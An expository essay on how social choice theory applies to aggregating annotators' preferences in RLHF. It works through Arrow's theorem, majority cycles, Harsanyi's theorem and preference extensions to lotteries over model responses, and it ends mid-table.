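# Aggregating Annotators' Preferences over Random Model Outputs: What Arrow's Theorem Rules Out and What Lotteries Allow

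## What annotators compare and what a model returns

Developers train language models partly on human judgements. Annotators read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and training makes answers of the preferred sort more likely. Annotators often disagree, so training also combines their judgements into something like a group decision. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences, has dealt with this problem for voters and candidates since the 1950s. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, rules out every method of ranking fixed options that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. A language model, however, draws its answer at random, and training sets the probability of each possible answer. Whether this randomness lets a group avoid the limits in Arrow's theorem depends on some distinctions that are easy to blur,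 beginning with the difference between what annotators compare and what a model returns.

### Prompts, responses and lotteries

A prompt is the text a user gives to a model, and a response is one complete text the model could return. The model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18.

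A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over complete responses, called a lottery, and each user who sends that prompt receives one draw from it. With only three responses A, B and C, a lottery is three non-negative numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns a lottery to every prompt, written π(y | x) for response y and prompt x; the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, a glossary for the field, has the same usage. A model that always gives the same response is a special case, with all the probability on one text, so moving from responses to lotteries adds possible outcomes without removing any.

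Annotators usually compare two texts and rarely see a lottery. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that a rule can in principle still take preferences over responses as input and return a distribution over responses, and that people might find distributions hard to compare anyway. They also see a case for random answers on controversial questions, since giving the same answer every time will leave out considerations on some side.

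### Preference training in outline

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

1. Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions and sample two or more responses to each of many prompts. This starting model is the reference policy.
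2. Annotators compare the responses to each prompt.
3. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every pair of prompt and response a number r(x, y), so that the responses annotators preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
4. They adjust the policy to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

For one prompt, the last step maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

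where the average E runs over responses drawn from the new policy π, and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two lotteries agree and grows as they part. If the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each, moving to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) costs about 0.07, and moving all the probability to A costs log 3, about 1.10.

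This problem has an exact solution when nothing limits the policy's form: multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the total is 1. Two things follow. The result depends on the reference policy as well as on the annotators, and if all rewards are equal it simply is the reference policy. And small differences in reward can matter a great deal. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7; with β = 0.01 the same gap multiplies them by about 22,000. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn for this reason that errors of aggregation which look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. (They write β for the inverse of the quantity used here.)

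Two other methods change the steps between the comparisons and the trained policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains it to an equilibrium of a game between two policies. Developers also use reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a sum is correct, which involves no aggregation of tastes. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes this as the same loop with a different reward.

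### Sampling, inconsistency and disagreement

This process is random in three ways. The model samples its response. An annotator who sees the same pair twice may choose differently. Annotators also differ, so the label on a pair depends on who happened to judge it.

People can be quite inconsistent when they judge the same pair of responses twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use stored facts about them, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small and the task too unusual to estimate consistency in annotation generally, and the study counted a second verdict of "about the same" as disagreement.

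*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that keep every annotator's label. Preferences diverged on about 39% of some 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% of some 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These counts alone do not show that people hold different views. Suppose four annotators all favour the same response, but each picks it 80% of the time. Each would agree with their own earlier label in 68% of cases, as in the memory study, yet the four would split on 59% of pairs. Stronger evidence of differing views comes from what the disagreements were about. In the paper's classification, over 75% of them involved matters on which reasonable people can want different things, such as length, complexity or a prompt that left the task open. The researchers based this classification on their own reading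 of examples, and their agreement with each other was moderate.

Standard training does not separate inconsistency from disagreement. As Halpern and colleagues observe, it treats conflicting labels as noisy readings of one shared truth. That is sensible for inconsistency, which averages out over enough labels, but not for disagreement, where there is no single underlying ranking to recover.

Only the model's sampling makes the output a lottery. A model that samples would still return a lottery if annotators were perfectly consistent and developers knew their exact rankings. If the model instead always gave its most probable response, it would return one fixed text, however noisy or divided the labels were. Sampling also does not necessarily reproduce the disagreement among people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people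 in five countries and ran 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely along two standard dimensions of values. The models' English responses almost all expressed secular and self-expressive values, even at a high temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen.

### An example with 100 annotators

One prompt in that study's discussion is "I'm struggling with a loss." Suppose a model could answer with religious comfort (A), secular sympathy (B), or a list of practical steps (C). Suppose also that 100 annotators firmly hold the following rankings.

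| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

This collection of everyone's preferences is called the profile. We compare two responses by counting how many annotators prefer each. The groups of 40 and 25 put A above B, so 65 annotators prefer A and 35 prefer B. The margin of A over B is the number who prefer A minus the number who prefer B, which is +30. We calculate the margins for the other pairs the same way.

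| Comparison | For | Against | Margin | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65 | 35 | +30 | 0.3 |
| B over C | 75 | 25 | +50 | 0.5 |
| C over A | 60 | 40 | +20 | 0.2 |

The normalised margin is the margin divided by the number of annotators who compared the two. The 0.65 behind the first row is the share of annotators who prefer A. It is often written as the probability that a randomly picked annotator prefers A, but no annotator in the example is unsure.

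A response that a majority prefers to each other response is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied such contests. There is none here, because A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. This is a majority cycle, and it occurs even though every annotator's ranking is consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the general condition for a cycle with these three rankings, which is that each group contains less than half of the annotators. Every pairwise contest sets two groups against the third, so the two together win. Once a group passes half, its favourite beats every other response. If 11 annotators switched to the first group's ranking, A would become the Condorcet winner.

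No set of scores can match majority preferences that form a cycle, since the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some set of scores fits the majority preferences if and only if there is no cycle. It also proves that, under a particular random model of annotators' rankings, at least one cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because real annotators' rankings may not follow that model, and even when three poor responses form a cycle, majorities can prefer another response to each of them.

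When the cycle is at the top, reasonable voting rules can pick different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters with the same majority cycle, for which three well-known rules each rank a different option first. Any method that names one winner must override some majority, and the rule determines which one.

### A group preference and a choice

Aggregation rules differ in what they return. A social welfare function turns a profile into a group preference over every pair of options. In the narrower usage of Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, these pairwise preferences must form a ranking. A social choice function returns only a winner. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, add the probabilistic social choice function, which returns a lottery. They regard a trained language model as one of these functions because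 it turns annotators' preferences into a distribution over responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, also take the distribution to be what matters for a generative model, whereas economists have concentrated on rankings and political scientists on winners.

In RLHF, the reward model is a group preference over responses, since its scores rank them, and the policy is a choice. Halpern and colleagues stress that good properties of the reward model need not carry over to the policy.

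Making a choice requires less than forming a group preference. A rule can give each of the three responses a third of the probability without determining whether the group thinks B is better than C. But if developers later withdraw C, perhaps because its practical steps turn out to be bad advice, the rule must choose again from A and B alone. A group preference would settle such cases in advance, whereas a rule that only makes choices has to be applied separately to each set of options, and one can then check whether those choices are consistent with each other.

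The options themselves may also be lotteries. A group preference over lotteries would have to rank, for example, an even chance of A or B against C for certain. Annotators have not made that comparison, and their rankings alone do not determine how they would make it.

### How annotation differs from an election

The example resembles an election with three candidates and 100 complete ballots, but real annotation is much less like one. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare elections with annotation and find differences in the options, the voters and the purpose.

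Unlike the candidates in an election, who are few and known to the voters, possible responses are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of only ten tokens. Annotators see a handful of responses, usually written by a language model, and this limits what anyone can learn from the labels. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses from a model in the ordinary way, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average, so an annotator who wanted such a response usually couldn't choose one. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

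Each comparison also tends to have few labels. Two annotators per comparison cost about twice as much as one, and Xiao and colleagues take one to be the usual number. They note that cycles can still occur in such data. In the running example, suppose that three annotators picked at random label one pair each. The chance that they reproduce the majority cycle is 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.60, or about 29%, and there is a further 3.5% chance of a cycle in the opposite direction. In the remaining two thirds of cases, the three labels form a consistent ranking, and the developers see no sign of a conflict. If one annotator labels all three pairs, the developers never see a cycle. Some datasets do have many labels per pair. The one that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released has 233,319 comparisons, and more than 2,582 of its sets of responses have at least ten annotators each, which is still far from 100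 full rankings.

Voters in an election are roughly the people the result will govern. Annotators are a small hired group, and Dai and Fleisig note that they do not always represent the wider population, so a policy that respects every annotator's ranking may still serve its users badly.

Preference training probably differs from an election most in its purpose. An election only has to produce a winner, but preference training has to produce something that works for responses nobody has judged and prompts nobody has tried. Dai and Fleisig therefore treat each prompt-response pair as an option and ask for a score on every pair. They divide the task into two problems, combining the preferences of people who disagree and extending the result to new text, and find that RLHF research has worked almost entirely on the second. Social choice theorems mostly concern the first and usually assume that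 the whole preference profile is known.

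## Arrow's theorem, and why lotteries alone do not remove it

Even if developers knew every annotator's full ranking of the responses, they would still need a rule for turning those rankings into a group preference. Before the 1950s, writers on voting had mostly studied particular rules, such as majority voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed conditions that any reasonable rule should meet, and proved that no rule meets them all.

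### The theorem and its conditions

Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, state the theorem for at least two people and at least three options. Each annotator has an ordering of the responses, which means they can compare any two, with ties allowed, and their comparisons are transitive, so someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. A social welfare function turns a profile, which consists of one ordering per annotator, into a single ordering for the group. The theorem places four conditions on this function.

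- Unrestricted domain: the function returns a group ordering for every possible profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the group's preference between two responses depends only on how each annotator ranks those two.
- Weak Pareto: if every annotator strictly prefers one response to another, so does the group.
- No dictator: there is no annotator whose strict preferences the group follows in every profile, whatever the others think.

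No social welfare function satisfies all four conditions, so any that satisfies the first three has a dictator. The list omits transitivity because the definition of a social welfare function already requires it.

The example with 100 annotators shows how familiar rules fail. In it, 40 annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25 rank them C, A, B. Majority rule satisfies IIA because it compares each pair of responses separately. It also respects unanimity and has no dictator. But here it produces a cycle, which is not an ordering.

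The Borda count always returns an ordering, but it violates IIA. It gives a response two points for every first place and one for every second place, so B has 110 points, A has 105 and C has 85. Suppose six of the 25 annotators who rank C first move it to second place, below A. A gains six points and overtakes B by 111 to 110, although no annotator has changed how they rank A against B.

Scoring only the responses on offer stops the Borda count from depending on unavailable ones, but it can make the count's choices inconsistent. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) discusses this repair, following the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose that developers withdraw C from the original example. If they keep the old scores, B stays ahead of A because of what annotators think about C. If they score only A and B, A wins by 65 to 35. The second method ignores C, as it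 should, but it chooses B from all three responses and A once C, which came last, is withdrawn, so no single group preference can account for both choices.

Weak Pareto does not constrain the group ranking in this profile, because annotators disagree about every pair. It would if the model could also return a garbled string D that all 100 annotators rank last, since the group would then have to rank D below the other three. A rule that ignored the annotators and ranked responses alphabetically would satisfy the other conditions but violate weak Pareto whenever every annotator preferred B to A.

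A rule that copies one annotator's ranking meets every condition except the last, which excludes a dictator. That condition is weak, since a rule that let two of the 100 annotators together decide everything would meet it. Anonymity, which requires that swapping annotators' names does not change the result, is much stronger. An anonymous rule cannot have a dictator, so the theorem also rules out anonymous rules that meet the other conditions.

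### How the proof works

The standard proof, which Le Breton and Weymark outline, uses coalitions of annotators. A coalition is decisive for A over B if the group prefers A to B whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever the other annotators prefer. The proof first shows that a coalition decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair, and then that any decisive coalition with more than one member contains a smaller decisive coalition.

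Suppose the group prefers A to B whenever every member of a coalition does and all the other annotators prefer B to A. Now suppose the coalition's members rank the responses A, B, C, while everyone outside it ranks B above both A and C. The group prefers A to B by assumption and B to C because everyone does, so by transitivity it prefers A to C. The outsiders could have ranked A and C either way, and by IIA only the rankings of A and C can affect the group's preference between them. The coalition is therefore decisive for A over C. Similar steps show that it is decisive for every other pair.

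Take any decisive coalition with at least two members and divide it into two parts. Let the first part rank the responses A, B, C, the second part B, C, A, and everyone outside the coalition C, A, B. The running example has this pattern, with the 40 and the 35 as the two parts and the 25 outside the coalition. Everyone in the coalition prefers B to C, so the group ranks B above C because the coalition is decisive. It remains to determine how the group ranks A and C.

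- If it prefers A to C, it sides with the first part against everybody else. The first part is then decisive on its own, by the previous argument.
- If it does not, then C is at least as good as A. Since B is better than C, transitivity makes B better than A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so the second part is decisive on its own.

Weak Pareto makes the set of all annotators decisive. Dividing it again and again leaves a single decisive annotator, who is a dictator.

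Majority cycles matter beyond majority rule because the second half of the proof depends on one. The proof also needs IIA to carry a conclusion from one profile to another, transitivity to join comparisons together, and a domain that contains the profiles it uses. Weakening any of these requirements could offer a way out. Le Breton and Weymark point out that the profiles used in the proof may not exist when preferences have more structure, and preferences over lotteries often do.

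### What the theorem means for RLHF

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to RLHF, using a voting rule to combine annotators' rankings of sequences of prompts and responses. The theorem shows that no rule meets every condition, and the paper's formal statement of it is correct. In the abstract and policy discussion, however, Mishra interprets it to mean that there is "no unique voting rule" for training a model democratically. This wrongly suggests that several rules are acceptable and that the theorem doesn't determine which to use. If developers give up a condition, the number of acceptable rules depends on which one they give up.

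We don't need Arrow's theorem to see that reasonable voting rules disagree. Mishra gives a profile with the same cycle as the running example, in groups of 30%, 45% and 25%. Counting first choices selects the favourite of the 45%. Eliminating the response with the fewest first choices and transferring its votes selects the favourite of the 30%, by 55% to 45%. The paper swaps these two outcomes. It advises developers to publish their voting rule or agree on a common one, which follows from this disagreement and would be sensible even if Arrow's theorem were false. The paper also draws on Sen's theorem about individual rights, which is a separate argument.

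In RLHF, Arrow's theorem has a narrower consequence, which concerns the reward model. A reward model gives every response a score, so its ranking is always transitive. If annotators may hold any rankings, any procedure that turns those rankings into scores must violate IIA or weak Pareto, or have a dictator. The policy, however, returns a lottery. The theorem does not apply to a rule that only chooses a lottery, for instance by drawing an annotator at random and returning that person's favourite, because such a rule produces no group ordering.

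### Letting the options be lotteries

One could, however, ask for a group preference over lotteries. One might hope this would help because lotteries add compromises, such as choosing each of three responses with probability one third, and because preferences over lotteries contain more information than rankings of the responses.

The usual way to describe such preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An annotator with expected-utility preferences has a number u(y) for each response y, called its utility, and prefers lottery p to lottery q when

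Σ p(y)u(y) > Σ q(y)u(y).

Suppose two annotators both rank the responses A, B, C, but the first has utilities (1, 0.5, 0) and the second has (1, 0.9, 0). They can choose either B for certain or a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The lottery is worth 0.7 to both, so the first annotator chooses the lottery and the second chooses B. Because their rankings are identical, only a choice between lotteries reveals how their preferences differ.

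The scale of these numbers is arbitrary, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change any comparison between lotteries. For example, (1, 0.9, 0) and (15, 14, 5) describe the same preferences. On either scale, the second annotator's gap between B and C is nine times the gap between A and B, but it does not yet make sense to say that this gap is larger than somebody else's.

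Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's result would still hold after this change. Brandl and Brandt note that when the group preference must be transitive, an impossibility follows directly from Arrow's theorem. Expected-utility annotators can rank the responses themselves in any order. Among lotteries between only A and B, an annotator who prefers A to B wants as much probability on A as possible, so preferences over these lotteries add no information beyond the annotators' rankings of A and B. Strength of preference shows up only in lotteries that involve a third response, and under IIA the group cannot use that information when comparing A with B. The group's ranking of the responses must therefore meet all of Arrow's conditions, and some annotator dictates it.

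This argument leaves open how the group compares lotteries, which later theorems also cover. Those theorems differ in how strong a version of IIA they assume and in how much they require of the group preference.

Le Breton applied IIA to every pair of lotteries in a 1986 result that appears in the survey by Le Breton and Weymark. For example, the group's preference between B and an equal chance of all three responses may depend only on each annotator's preference between those two options. Even if the group preference is only required to be an ordering, and need not take the expected-utility form, there is still a dictator whenever there are three or more responses. The proof uses the fact that expected-utility annotators can rank almost any three lotteries in every possible way. The exceptions are lotteries that lie on one line, such as A, B and an even chance of the two, because someone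 who is indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between either of them and the mixture. Arrow's theorem gives a dictator on each triple that can be ranked in every way. Two such triples with two lotteries in common must have the same dictator, and a chain of overlapping triples connects any pair of lotteries to any other.

Sen's 1970 version lets the group's preference depend on everyone's utilities, but requires it to stay the same when anyone's utilities are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. IIA then becomes as strict as in Arrow's theorem. For example, suppose one annotator has utilities of 1 for A and 1/3 for B, and another has 1 and 1/2. Multiplying the first pair by 3/4 and adding 1/4 gives the second, so only the fact that both annotators prefer A can affect the group's preference between A and B. Sen allowed every possible utility function, whereas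 utilities over lotteries must be averages of utilities over responses, so his result does not directly cover lotteries. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, showed that the impossibility holds for expected utilities too.

Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved Samuelson's conjecture with a weaker form of IIA. According to Brandl and Brandt, this form applies only to sets containing all the lotteries over some of the responses. The proof also requires the group preference to take the expected-utility form, and there must be at least four responses. With only three, one annotator would still dictate the ranking of the responses, but the group could set the utility of the middle response by averaging everyone's, so its preferences over lotteries could differ from that annotator's.

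| Result | IIA applies to | Group preference | What the dictator controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Breton | Every pair of lotteries | An ordering | Strict preferences over lotteries |
| Sen, extended by Mongin | Every pair of lotteries | An ordering | Strict preferences over lotteries |
| Schmeidler and Kalai | All lotteries over a given set of responses | Expected utility | The entire group preference |

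The weaker version of IIA is more natural for language models. Developers who withdraw a response remove every lottery that uses it and keep all the others. They have no obvious reason to consider a choice between exactly two lotteries. Rejecting only Le Breton's strong version of IIA would still leave the theorem of Schmeidler and Kalai to deal with.

That theorem also assumes that the aggregation rule is continuous, meaning roughly that small changes in people's preferences do not make the group's preferences jump. An anonymous LessWrong post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), proposed dropping continuity to avoid the theorem's conclusion. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew and understood more.) The post treated continuity as an assumption about how individuals value lotteries, but, as one commenter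 explained, it is about the rule for combining individuals' preferences.

The sources conflict on whether dropping continuity would help. Schmeidler and Kalai state in their abstract that the conjecture is false without it. Brandl and Brandt report that Hylland showed the assumption to be unnecessary in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1980), a comment on the earlier article. Both can be right only if the other conditions differ somewhat. Dropping continuity makes no difference to the group's ranking of responses, because the direct argument from Arrow's theorem never uses it. A discontinuous rule with a transitive group preference would still let one annotator dictate that ranking.

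### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 seems to point the other way. Suppose that every annotator has expected-utility preferences, and that the group does too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every annotator is, a condition called Pareto indifference. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the annotators' utilities:

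u(p) = a₁u₁(p) + … + aₙuₙ(p) + b.

Pareto indifference means that the group's utility for a lottery can depend only on each annotator's expected utility. An even chance of two lotteries gives each annotator the average of their expected utilities for the two, and it must likewise give the group the average of its two utilities. The function from the annotators' utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

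Suppose every annotator in the running example gives their first, second and third choices utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. With equal weights, A scores 52.5, B 55 and C 42.5. The group's preference is transitive, with B at the top, and no annotator is a dictator. A lottery's score is an average of the scores of its responses, so no lottery can score higher than B. More generally, if a group has expected-utility preferences, a lottery between tied responses is as good as either response but never better.

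The theorem does not determine the weights, and the outcome depends on them. Doubling the utilities of the 40 annotators in the first group to 2, 1 and 0 changes none of their preferences over lotteries, but the totals become 92.5 for A, 75 for B and 42.5 for C, so A now wins. Keeping the old scale and giving those 40 people double weight would have the same effect. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how one person's unit of utility compares with another's.

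Harsanyi's theorem also concerns a single profile, so it is consistent with the impossibility results. It does not link the weights for one profile to the weights for another. Sen objected that a proper foundation for utilitarianism would fix the weights before looking at the utilities. Mongin agreed, and noted that one cannot even state the requirement that people count equally when considering only one profile.

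Mongin answered the objection with a version that covers all profiles. It takes everyone's utilities as given and applies IIA to them, so if two profiles assign each person the same utilities for two lotteries, the group must rank those lotteries the same way in both. If Pareto indifference also holds, the group preference follows expected utility, and there are at least three responses, then the same set of weights applies to every profile. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) show that adding anonymity makes the formula symmetric.

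The same article by Mongin thus contains both an impossibility result and a possibility result for people with expected utilities. The group can add up the utilities if their scale is meaningful. Otherwise, IIA reduces each person's utilities for two options to a ranking, and a dictatorship follows.

A similar difficulty can arise in machine learning without any voters. In *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, Muandet (2022) considered an algorithm that learns from three or more sources of data, such as hospitals, and measures a model's error on each. If the algorithm's choice must not depend on the scale of any source's errors, and it also satisfies conditions like Arrow's, it can only minimise the error on one source and ignore the rest. The assumption about scale is easier to reject here than for annotators, because two hospitals may well measure errors in the same units, whereas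 annotators' utilities have no common unit.

It is also somewhat unclear what the utilities measure. Someone who accepts B for certain over a 70% chance of A may like B nearly as much as A, or may dislike risk. Sen therefore argued that a sum of expected utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) reply by starting with a utilitarian ranking of options that involve no risk. If that ranking can be extended to lotteries under Harsanyi's conditions, anyone who accepts the conditions must evaluate options by a weighted version of the same sum. This answers the objection that the theorem is unrelated to utilitarianism, but it does not help a developer find the weights, because it assumes that adding up well-being makes sense.

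### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

An obvious way to fix the scale is to give each annotator's worst response a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then add the utilities across annotators. The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens axiomatized this rule, called relative utilitarianism, in 1999. It treats annotators alike, uses their strength of preference and always returns a transitive group preference, but Brandl and Brandt show with a two-annotator example that it violates IIA.

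| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second annotator | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |
| First annotator, revised | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| New total | 4/3 | 3/2 | 0 |

A leads at first, but B leads after the first annotator's middle value rises to 1/2. Yet the first annotator still prefers A to B, the second still prefers B to A, and both rank all lotteries between A and B as before.

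Only the first annotator's opinion of C changed. Adding 1 to the original utilities and halving the results gives (1, 1/2, 1/2), which describes the same preferences and differs from the revised utilities of (1, 1/2, 0) only in the value of C. Because C is now worse than B, C alone is scaled to 0, and this shrinks the gap between A and B. Commenters on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* also traced the problem to the scaling, which depends on which options one includes. If developers removed C and scaled the utilities again, A and B would tie both before and after the annotator's change of opinion.

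How serious this is depends on the case. If the first annotator would accept B much more readily than C, it may seem right for the group to take that into account. But annotators see only a few of a language model's possible responses, and the worst one that developers include might be mildly disappointing or might be dangerous advice. Under relative utilitarianism, that difference can change how much an annotator's preference between two good responses counts.

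### Which assumptions an escape could drop

Since allowing lotteries is not enough, something else has to go. There are four main candidates.

- Transitivity. A group preference that contains cycles can still have a best lottery, and the positive theorem of Brandl and Brandt relies on this. Dropping transitivity is not sufficient by itself, however. They also show that with four or more responses and expected-utility annotators, no anonymous rule satisfies IIA and Pareto optimality even if the group preference may cycle, so long as it remains continuous, convex and symmetric in their sense. Annotators' preferences over lotteries must take a different form as well.
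- The full range of preferences. If each annotator merely divides responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones, with utilities of 1 and 0, then counting approvals meets all the conditions. Other restrictions prevent majority cycles. But Le Breton and Weymark find that most of the restrictions economists consider natural leave the impossibility in place, so the restriction has to be of the right kind.
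- IIA. Dhillon and Mertens replaced it with a weaker condition, which applies only when everyone regards each missing option as equivalent to some option that remains. Relative utilitarianism satisfies that condition when annotators have expected-utility preferences.
- Non-comparability of utilities. If one person's utilities are on the same scale as another's, the group can add them up and satisfy IIA as Mongin states it. The cost is that anyone with very large utilities can outweigh everybody else. Developers would also have to get the common scale from somewhere, and a label that records only which of two responses an annotator preferred does not supply it.

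## From preferences over responses to preferences over lotteries

Annotators rank individual responses, but developers choose a lottery over responses when they train a model. To compare lotteries on an annotator's behalf, developers need a preference extension, a rule that turns a ranking of responses into preferences over lotteries. Different extensions can lead to different choices for the same group of annotators.

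In the running example, suppose the 100 annotators must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The 35 who rank B first choose B, and the 25 who rank it last choose the lottery. The 40 who rank the responses A, B, C could choose either, so B wins by 75 to 25 if they all choose it and loses by 65 to 35 if they all choose the lottery.

### Three ways to extend a ranking

Suppose first that these 40 annotators have expected-utility preferences, with utilities of 1 for A and 0 for C. The lottery then has an expected utility of 0.5, so each annotator chooses B over the lottery if B's utility is above 0.5. Their rankings don't determine whether it is.

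Stochastic dominance keeps only the comparisons between lotteries that do not depend on the utilities a ranking leaves out. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) defines it for assigning objects to people by lottery. One lottery dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that fits the ranking. This holds when, for each response, the first lottery is at least as likely to return that response or a better one. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and B to C. An even chance of A or B then dominates getting B for certain. But an even chance of A or C is more likely to return A than getting B for certain is, and less likely to return B or better, so neither dominates the other.

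Such gaps are common. If we pick two lotteries over m responses uniformly at random, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/m. That is two thirds for three responses and one fifth for ten. A language model could give so many responses that the chance is close to zero.

Pairwise comparison fills the gaps without using any more information. Draw one response from each lottery independently. The annotator prefers p to q if p is more likely to return the better response:

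Σ p(a)q(b) > Σ q(a)p(b),

where both sums run over all pairs in which the annotator prefers a to b. B loses to the even mix when the mix returns A and beats it when the mix returns C, so the 40 annotators are indifferent. If the chance of A rises to 51%, they prefer the mix, whether C is slightly worse than B or dangerous advice. As Becker and colleagues note, pairwise comparison agrees with stochastic dominance wherever the latter ranks two lotteries. It is also the extension that a theorem of Brandl and Brandt singles out.

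The choice of extension affects which outcomes look wasteful. In the probabilistic serial rule, people claim probability shares of their favourite remaining object, all at the same speed. Under stochastic dominance, no other assignment is better than the resulting one for someone and at least as good for everyone else, but under pairwise comparison there is often another that everybody strictly prefers. Becker and colleagues cite simulations in which this happened in over a quarter of preference profiles with four people and over 90% with seven.

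### Continuity, convexity and symmetry

Expected utility and pairwise comparison are special cases of one mathematical form. Brandl and Brandt derive this form from three conditions on an individual's preferences. For any lottery p, let U(p) be the set of lotteries the annotator strictly prefers to p, L(p) the set they consider strictly worse, and I(p) the set they consider equally good. The symbol ~ means "is as good as".

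- Continuity: U(p) and L(p) are open sets. If an annotator strictly prefers one lottery to another, a small enough change in either lottery's probabilities does not remove that preference.
- Convexity: U(p), L(p), U(p) ∪ I(p) and L(p) ∪ I(p) are convex sets. If two lotteries are both better than p, so is every mixture of them, and the same holds for two lotteries that are both worse, both at least as good or both at most as good.
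- Symmetry: for any lotteries p, q and r and any λ between 0 and 1, if q ~ ½p + ½r and λp + (1 − λ)r ~ ½p + ½q, then λr + (1 − λ)p ~ ½r + ½q.

Symmetry, which comes from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, is the least intuitive of the three. It applies when a lottery q lies midway in value between lotteries p and r. Let λ be the probability of p at which a mix of p and r is as good as an even chance of p or q. Symmetry requires that λ stay the same when p and r are swapped. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. A 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C is as good as an even chance of A or B, since both are worth 0.75. If A and C are swapped, both lotteries are worth 0.25, so they are still equally good. Under pairwise comparison, λ is two thirds instead of three quarters, but the swap does not change it either.

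Fishburn's idea behind symmetry was that p is better than q by exactly as much as q is worse than p, and he was unsure whether this was a convention or could be tested. Without symmetry, some odd preferences satisfy the other two conditions. Suppose an annotator comparing two lotteries over A and B prefers one exactly when it gives A a probability above two thirds and the other gives A a probability below one third. This annotator prefers a 70% chance of A to a 30% chance, but is indifferent between a 40% chance and either of them.

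Brandl and Brandt prove that preferences satisfy all three conditions if and only if a skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility represents them. This is a function φ of two lotteries, positive when the annotator prefers the first. Skew-symmetric means that φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p). Bilinear means that φ averages over both lotteries:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(a)q(b)φ(a, b), summed over all responses a and b.

Roughly, convexity gives the sets of better and worse lotteries flat boundaries, which linear functions can describe. Symmetry rules out wide bands of indifference like the one above and puts the functions for different lotteries on a common scale.

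The values of φ for pairs of responses therefore determine every preference between lotteries. Expected utility sets φ(a, b) = u(a) − u(b). Pairwise comparison sets φ(a, b) to +1 if the annotator prefers a, −1 if they prefer b and 0 if they are indifferent.

| Preferences of someone who ranks A, B, C | φ(A, B) | φ(B, C) | φ(A, C) | φ(B, even mix of A and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
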